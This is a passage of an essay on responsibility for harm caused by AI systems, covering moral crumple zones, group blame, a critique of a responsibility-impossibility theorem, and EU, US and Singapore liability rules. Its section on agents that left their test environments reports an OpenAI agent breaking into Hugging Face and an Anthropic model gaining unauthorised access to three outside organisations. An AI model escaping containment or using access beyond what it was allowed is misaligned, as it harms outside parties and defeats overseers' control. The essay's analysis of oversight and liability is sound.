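Suppose a hospital employs a doctor to approve 1,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves about 29 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the doctor can check 96 decisions and has no time for the other 904. When one of those harms a patient, the doctor will be on record as having approved it. The doctor had the formal power to stop the decision but lacked the time to find out it was wrong.

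Longo, who applies Elish's idea to rescue teams working with drones, says that effective oversight requires a supervisor to have real power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Without these, requiring a person to approve every decision can make matters worse, because it encourages routine approval and moves responsibility from institutions to frontline staff.

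A responsibility gap, which leaves nobody to blame, can contribute to a moral crumple zone, in which people blame the wrong person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing the philosopher John Danaher, warn that people who can't find a legitimate target for their anger may look for a scapegoat. The nearest employee is easy to find, and blaming them costs the organisation less than redesigning the system.

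This weakens Königs's reassurance. Careless managers may deserve blame, but they have little reason to become more careful if the blame reliably falls on their staff.

Longo suggests that organisations match each person's responsibility to their ability and authority. Engineers would be responsible for showing uncertainty honestly, operators for deciding when to intervene, commanders for the mission's goals and acceptable risks, and the organisation for training and procedures. In the hospital, the doctor would be responsible for missing an error that was obvious within 29 seconds, and the managers for allowing only 29 seconds. Such a plan works only if someone writes it before an accident, because afterwards everyone has a reason to play down their own role.

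### Blaming the group itself

Another proposal is to hold the group itself responsible. Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that a group agent can deserve blame if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes. A company with a board, a safety department and a procedure for stopping production may meet all three conditions.

The medical panel is an example of why we might need to hold a group itself responsible. Its voting rule led it to treat a patient although every member thought it shouldn't. If the patient dies, each member can truthfully say that they opposed the treatment. The panel's procedure produced the decision, and the panel can explain it, apologise and change the rule.

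Pettit also argues that if groups never deserved blame, people could avoid it by organising their work so that no individual was ever at fault. In his view, holding the group responsible gives its members a reason to fix the organisation, including parts for which none of them is personally to blame.

The main objection is that a group can't suffer. A fine on a company takes money from its shareholders, and perhaps also from its employees and customers, most of whom did nothing wrong. Managers may welcome blame for the company if it draws attention away from them. Pettit's view avoids part of this objection, because a group and its members can both be responsible. Someone who designed the panel's voting rule knowing it could produce such decisions may also deserve blame.

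A more serious limit is that many networks aren't group agents. The 20 pharmacy suppliers have no shared procedure for making decisions, and neither do Natalie, Chris and the two developers. Neither network could respond to blame or change anything as a group. The proposal is more useful for a single organisation, such as the hospital that connected the 20 parts.

Some researchers would hold an AI system itself accountable. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize when the owner is out of reach, even though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. In the same way, a court could seize the agent's money or shut down its software.

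This could compensate victims and stop further harm, but only if the agent has money and the court can reach its servers. It also wouldn't show that the agent deserved blame. In the email case, another AI agent put Ash on an "arrests" list for credential theft, although the password was Natalie's and she had asked for the deletion. The listing didn't repair the account or prevent the same thing from happening again.

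### A claimed proof of impossibility

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) claims to prove that responsibility cannot be divided fairly in some hybrid collectives. The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain both people and AI systems. For example, a diagnostic model might advise a second model, which recommends a treatment to a doctor, whose corrections then influence the first model.

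They assume that every possible type of outcome requires a division of responsibility into shares, and that a fair division satisfies four axioms:

- *Attributability*: a member receives a share only if they affected the outcome.
- *Foreseeability*: a member's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one member's share reaches some minimum.
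- *Completeness*: the shares add up to 100%.

One measure of an AI system's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often the system acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If both are 0.9, its autonomy is 0.81. *A* is the lowest autonomy of any AI system in the loop.

The proof relies on a *lemma*, or preliminary result, which states that for certain outcomes produced by the loop, no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*. By the foreseeability axiom, no member's share can then exceed 1 − *A* either. Members outside the loop have no effect on these outcomes, so they receive nothing. For a loop of *n* members,

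total of all shares ≤ *n* × (1 − *A*)

Completeness requires the members' shares of responsibility to total 1, which is impossible if autonomy *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of members. This threshold is about 0.67 for three members and 0.9 for ten. In a loop of three members with an autonomy of 0.8, each share is at most 0.2 and the total is at most 0.6, so at least 40% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The contradiction does not depend on the non-vacuity axiom.

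Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that a fair division always exists below the threshold, and that groups without such loops never have the problem, however autonomous their AI systems are. They report that 3,000 simulated groups confirmed their predictions, but they present the simulations only as a check of the model's internal consistency. The simulations calculated the missing responsibility from the same formula as the theorem, so they could hardly have contradicted it.

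### Why the proof fails

The foreseeability axiom rules out ordinary judgements even about people acting alone. Suppose a drunk driver has a 5% chance of causing a crash on the way home and causes one, with no contribution from anyone else. Almost everyone would say the driver is fully to blame, but foreseeability limits the driver's share of responsibility to 5%. Attributability assigns none to anyone else, and completeness requires the shares to total 100%. The axioms therefore contradict each other even without an AI system or feedback loop.

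The axiom seems to confuse two probabilities. Tibebu and Shemtaga base it partly on the legal idea that liability should depend on the probability that the defendant *caused* the harm. Once the crash has happened, that probability may be close to 100%. The 5% is the probability, before the journey, that a crash would happen. People who take small risks with other people's lives can deserve full blame when the harm occurs.

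The axioms are also impossible to satisfy whenever there are more types of outcome than members, even if the AI system has no autonomy. Together, the foreseeability and completeness axioms require the members' probabilities for each type of outcome to add up to at least 1. But each member's probabilities for all the possible types of outcome add up to exactly 1. Suppose two doctors and an AI system treat a patient who may recover, stay the same, get worse or die. The axioms require a total of at least 4 for the four outcomes, but the three members' probabilities add up to only 3.

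The lemma has a separate flaw. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that a highly autonomous AI system leaves the other members with little information about the outcome, and they wrongly conclude that these members must consider it improbable. If 90% of patients with a certain disease recover, a doctor who knows nothing else about a patient can still put the probability of recovery at 0.9. With an autonomy of 0.8, the lemma would limit this probability to 0.2.

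Their own appendix contains a more careful formula, in which the outcome's prior probability (how likely it is before anyone has specific information) appears as a separate term:

foreseeability ≤ prior probability + a term that depends on information

With no information, the second term is zero, so this limit equals the prior probability, 0.9 in the example. The appendix then gives the lemma's limit as 1 − *A*, without explaining why the prior probability is gone. If all three members of a loop can foresee an outcome with a probability of 0.9, each can take a third of the responsibility without violating the foreseeability axiom. For rare outcomes, the shares may well add up to less than 100%, but the drunk driver example shows that rarity can cause this without any autonomy.

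The positive claim about groups below the threshold fails too. Tibebu and Shemtaga construct a fair division by dividing each member's probability by the total for all members. This satisfies the foreseeability axiom only if the total is at least 1. They derive that condition from a legal theory of causation, but the theory concerns who contributed to a harm, not how probable the harm was.

In one of the paper's examples, a doctor and two AI systems form a loop in which the lowest autonomy is 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.67. The paper calculates a total foreseeability of 3 × 0.825 = 2.475 and concludes that this is more than enough to cover all the responsibility. But 2.475 is only the maximum that its lemma allows. If each member puts the probability of the patient's death at 10%, the actual total is 0.3. The paper's method would still give each member a third of the responsibility,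 although the foreseeability axiom allows only a tenth.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that fair division is impossible above the threshold or possible below it. It also doesn't show that feedback loops are what matters, because the drunk driver isn't part of one.

### What survives

If there were an independent reason to limit each of three people's shares of responsibility to 20%, together they could bear at most 60% of it. Such a reason might exist in a large organisation where everyone made only a minor mistake. But it would have to be based on what these people did and should have known, because the level of autonomy alone doesn't justify a limit.

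Tibebu and Shemtaga's ways out of the contradiction are also useful, even though their proof of it fails. One is to weaken completeness, for example by requiring the shares to add up to only 50%, which would raise their threshold for three members from 0.67 to 0.83. They regard unassigned responsibility as a failure of governance. But some harms are accidents, so a rule that always distributes 100% of the blame will sometimes blame people who did nothing wrong, which is how moral crumple zones arise.

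Another way out is to assign responsibility to groups of members as well as to individuals. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that their impossibility result no longer holds if responsibility requires only that the collective caused the outcome. This fits Pettit's argument, but the solution helps only where the members form a group that can answer for what it did.

Treating blame as a fixed amount to share out may also be a mistake. If two people together push a stranger's car off a cliff, and neither could have moved it alone, each may be fully to blame. Shares that add up to 100% make more sense for compensation, because the car's owner should be paid its value only once.

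A better foreseeability axiom would ask whether a member took a risk that they should have recognised as unreasonable. By that standard, the drunk driver is fully to blame, even though most such journeys end safely. If a loop of people and AI systems caused harm, someone would be to blame unless all the people involved had acted reasonably, including those who decided to connect the systems.

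## What do law and institutions do to make someone answerable?

Courts often order people and companies to pay for harm without deciding that anyone deserves moral blame. Liability compensates victims and gives people who could prevent harm a reason to do so. But it doesn't necessarily give anyone a say in what an AI system is for, because a company can compensate every victim in full and keep pursuing the same aim.

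### Liability without a controlling mind

*Vicarious liability* makes one person pay for another's wrong. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while working, the employer owes compensation even if it chose and trained the driver well. The rule fits AI agents badly because it applies only when somebody else has done wrong, and the law treats an AI agent as software, which can't commit a wrong.

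Krook discusses the British case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 after a companion chatbot had praised his plan. Under English law, a person who answers "oh goody" to a murder plan counts as encouraging it. The judge found that the chatbot's words contributed to Chail's crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was guilty and did not focus on the liability of the company behind it.

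Under *strict liability*, the victim doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. In the automated pharmacy with 20 careful suppliers, an injured patient would lose a claim based on carelessness. If one company had sold the whole pharmacy and were strictly liable for it, the patient could win. That company would also have a reason to check how the parts work together before selling them.

*Corporate liability* treats the company itself as the wrongdoer. English criminal courts traditionally looked for a "directing mind", someone senior enough for their thoughts to count as the company's. In 1971 the supermarket chain Tesco escaped conviction over a misleading price because the person at fault was only a shop manager. Under the Bribery Act 2010, by contrast, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent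 bribery. Lawmakers could write a similar offence for AI agents, with no need to prove a guilty mind.

Krook proposes giving developers corporate governance duties and holding them strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. Users and the people agents hire would be strictly liable for commonly known risks. That seems harsh on hired workers, who may see only one innocent-looking step of a plan.

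### One claim for 100,000 euros

Suppose a developer supplies an AI agent to a property manager, which uses it in rented flats. A landlord tells the agent to cut costs, and it switches off a boiler alarm. A tenant suffers carbon monoxide poisoning and wins 100,000 euros in damages. The court finds the developer 30% responsible, the property manager 20% and the landlord 50%, but the landlord is bankrupt.

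With *shared* (or several) liability, each party owes only its own part. With *joint and several* liability, the tenant can demand the full amount from any one party, such as the property manager, and whoever pays can then try to recover money from the others.

| | Shared liability | Joint liability, landlord's part divided | Joint liability, landlord's part not divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer finally pays | 30,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
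| Property manager finally pays | 20,000 | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Landlord finally pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tenant receives | 50,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The middle column splits the landlord's 50,000 in the ratio 30 to 20. In the last column, the property manager recovers only the developer's own 30,000 and bears the rest. National laws differ on this point.

Joint liability moves the risk that a liable party can't pay from the victim to the solvent parties. A property manager that may have to cover a bankrupt landlord's share has good reason to check its customers or require them to buy insurance. The landlord has nothing to lose, so it has little financial reason to be careful with or without joint liability.

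### The revised Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the EU's rules on defective products and counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable, even if it was not at fault, when its product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging that safety, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of connecting it to other products.

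If the agent in the flats was defective, the tenant could claim all 100,000 euros from the developer. The landlord's mistake would not reduce the claim, because the directive does not allow reductions for a third party's conduct. The property manager would also be liable if it had sold the agent under its own name or substantially modified it. If several companies are liable, their liability is joint and several, so the tenant could claim the full amount from any one of them.

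The directive also eases the burden of proving which part failed. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely. Companies can rebut these presumptions.

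However, under the directive only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The imagined small business that lost a week of orders when its agent wiped its email would get nothing. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money, and that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear its agent's losses.

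A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and this defence preserves a version of the responsibility gap. Countries can depart from this rule. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany will keep it, apart from an existing exception for genetic engineering. Under these rules, a victim of an undiscoverable defect could receive full compensation in Finland but nothing in Germany.

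Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late summer, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and twelve further behind. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a state writes it into national law, so victims in late countries may have to rely on older rules or sue the state.

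If every liable company is insolvent, the directive lets countries pay victims from a compensation scheme but doesn't oblige them to have one.

### Who owes what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that apply before harm occurs, both on *providers*, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on *deployers*, who use them in their work. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

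| Who | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models | transparency and, for the most powerful models, assessing and reducing risks | 2 August 2025 |
| Providers of chatbots, and deployers of systems that generate content | telling people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers and deployers of high-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | risk management, activity logs and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
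| Providers and deployers of high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as surgical robots | the same | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, citing delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Most AI systems will carry no duties under the Act, 85% of them by the Commission's estimate when it proposed the law.

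The law firm Slaughter and May notes that a deployer who heavily modifies a high-risk system or puts its own brand on it may become its provider. This makes it harder for a company to reshape a system and then blame whoever built the original.

The EU AI Act can change how providers of general-purpose models behave, because the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales, though the fines don't go to victims. The Act's rules on human oversight come closer to letting someone steer a system, since deployers of high-risk systems will have to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. But a person overseeing a hiring system may be able to stop a harmful decision about an applicant without having any say in what the employer is looking for.

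### Agents that left their test environments

A dispute over two incidents shows where these duties become unclear. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and asked for more. One topic was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

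Bloomberg reported that the European Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The companies may owe no duty here, because the Act exempts research. Some lawyers argue that this leaves the Commission with no authority over testing. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption covers work done before a model reaches the market, so the answer may depend partly on whether each model was already on sale. Exempting research makes sense when a failed test harms nobody outside the laboratory, but it is harder to defend once a test has damaged someone else's systems.

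Even a successful investigation would not compensate the organisations that the agents attacked. The revised Product Liability Directive wouldn't help them either, because it compensates only natural persons and doesn't make a manufacturer liable for a product it never put on the market. The organisations would have to rely on contracts or on ordinary national law, which would usually require them to prove carelessness.

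In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the rules to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That argument is reasonable for prevention, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation, so it can't replace a liability law.

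### Singapore and the United States

In January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for AI agents, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes as guidance for organisations. Under the framework, organisations that deploy agents, and the people within them, should remain accountable for what the agents do. They should also agree with their suppliers on who is responsible for what (summary on Mondaq). A May update distinguishes the role of companies that provide a platform for agents from the role of those that build systems or apps (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

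The update also suggests monitoring how often human reviewers override an agent and how long they take. Response times would quickly reveal cases like the doctor who has 29 seconds for each decision. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because the agent may be right most of the time. The framework may change how organisations that follow it behave, but guidance alone doesn't give victims a legal claim.

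The United States has no comparable federal law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That appears to cover an agent that attacks an outside company, a kind of victim that European product law leaves out. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Of all these rules, this one is most clearly about steering, though it would give the power to officials and not directly to the people an AI system affects. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

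For now, the federal government relies on voluntary promises. In September 2026, AI companies signed a White House accord, and in December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor can find dangerous practices and embarrass a company into changing them. But an auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient to keep the contract, and an audit doesn't compensate people who have been harmed.

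### Identification and records

A victim has to find an AI agent's owner before suing them. Singapore's framework recommends giving each agent a unique identity tied to a supervising agent or user, according to a summary on Mondaq. Leibo and colleagues suggest registering agents with a trusted authority or giving them a cryptographic identity, so that courts and others can reach an agent even if nobody knows who owns it.

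Identification would help most in Krook's scenario where an anonymous user sets an agent to work. It would help less if the agent ran on open-source code from hundreds of contributors, because knowing which agent caused the harm doesn't settle who should pay. People who plan to do harm won't register voluntarily, but banks and hiring platforms could make unregistered agents less useful by refusing to deal with them.

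Records of what an agent did, and on whose instructions, help courts decide who was careless. They may also make staff more careful. However, the Product Liability Directive only requires companies to disclose evidence they already have, so a company that expects lawsuits may prefer to keep fewer records. Mandatory logs remove that option, but the AI Act will require them only for high-risk systems.

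Records can also show whether an agent's behaviour changes when managers change its instructions, but someone has to check the records and have the power to act on what they show.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would solve the tenant's problem without making the property manager pay the landlord's share. If the landlord's insurer covered the missing 50,000 euros, the tenant would be compensated in full even under shared liability.

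Insurance can also reward caution. Suppose a landlord has a 1% chance per year of causing a loss of 100,000 euros. A fair annual premium, ignoring the insurer's costs, is 1,000 euros. If a safeguard halves the risk and the insurer can verify it, the premium falls to 500 euros, so the landlord saves money if the safeguard costs less than 500 euros a year. If the insurer can't verify it, the premium stays the same with or without the safeguard, and the landlord has less reason to install it.

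Correlated errors are a bigger problem. An insurer with 1,000 such customers collects a million euros a year and expects to pay out the same amount on about ten claims. But if all the customers use the same model, one faulty update could harm every tenant at once and produce claims of 100 million euros. Insurers can exclude such losses from their policies. Reed Smith advises companies to check their insurance for exclusions before the new product rules apply.

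An insurer can demand safer settings, which gives it some influence over how people use an agent. But the insurer has no particular interest in whether the agent's goal is good, as long as claims stay low.

### Legal personhood

Leibo and colleagues think lawmakers could give an AI agent only some parts of legal personhood. For example, an agent could sign contracts and face penalties without having a vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it is conscious.

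Owners could use the agent to avoid liability. If the agent in the flats were the only liable party and held 5,000 euros, the tenant would receive 5,000 of the 100,000. Personhood therefore helps victims only if it adds a defendant without releasing the people behind the agent, or if the law requires the agent to hold enough money or insurance. Krook concludes that making agents themselves responsible for crimes is impractical.

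Giving an AI agent legal status could also weaken people's influence over its goals. Leibo and colleagues discuss ships, which a court can seize, and the Whanganui River, which New Zealand made a legal person in 2017, partly to recognise people's duties towards it. An agent with a status like a ship's would be easier to hold to account. But if it had protections like the river's, its owner might no longer be free to change its goals.

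### Fixed roles

Institutions can also divide power in advance. The law and bureaucracy that Evans and colleagues praise depend on roles that outlast the people who fill them. A judge decides cases but doesn't choose which ones to bring, and a company's accountant shouldn't audit the books they keep.

A hospital could apply this to the doctor who has to approve 1,000 AI decisions a day. Instead of spending 29 seconds on each, the doctor could properly check 96 chosen at random and have the authority to stop the system if too many were wrong. If the system were wrong 5% of the time, the doctor would find at least one mistake on more than 99% of days (1 − 0.95⁹⁶), and about five a day on average. The hospital would learn how reliable the system is without turning the doctor into a moral crumple zone. But about 45 mistakes a day would still reach patients, so the hospital would also need insurance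 or another way to compensate them.

To give people influence over the goal, the hospital needs someone responsible for setting it and someone else who checks whether the system follows it. Suppose a board that includes patients decides that the AI system should withhold a risky drug in doubtful cases. An auditor could give the system the same doubtful cases before and after the decision and check whether it now recommends the drug less often. The auditor should report to the board and not to the managers who run the system, because the managers would look bad if the system hadn't followed the decision.
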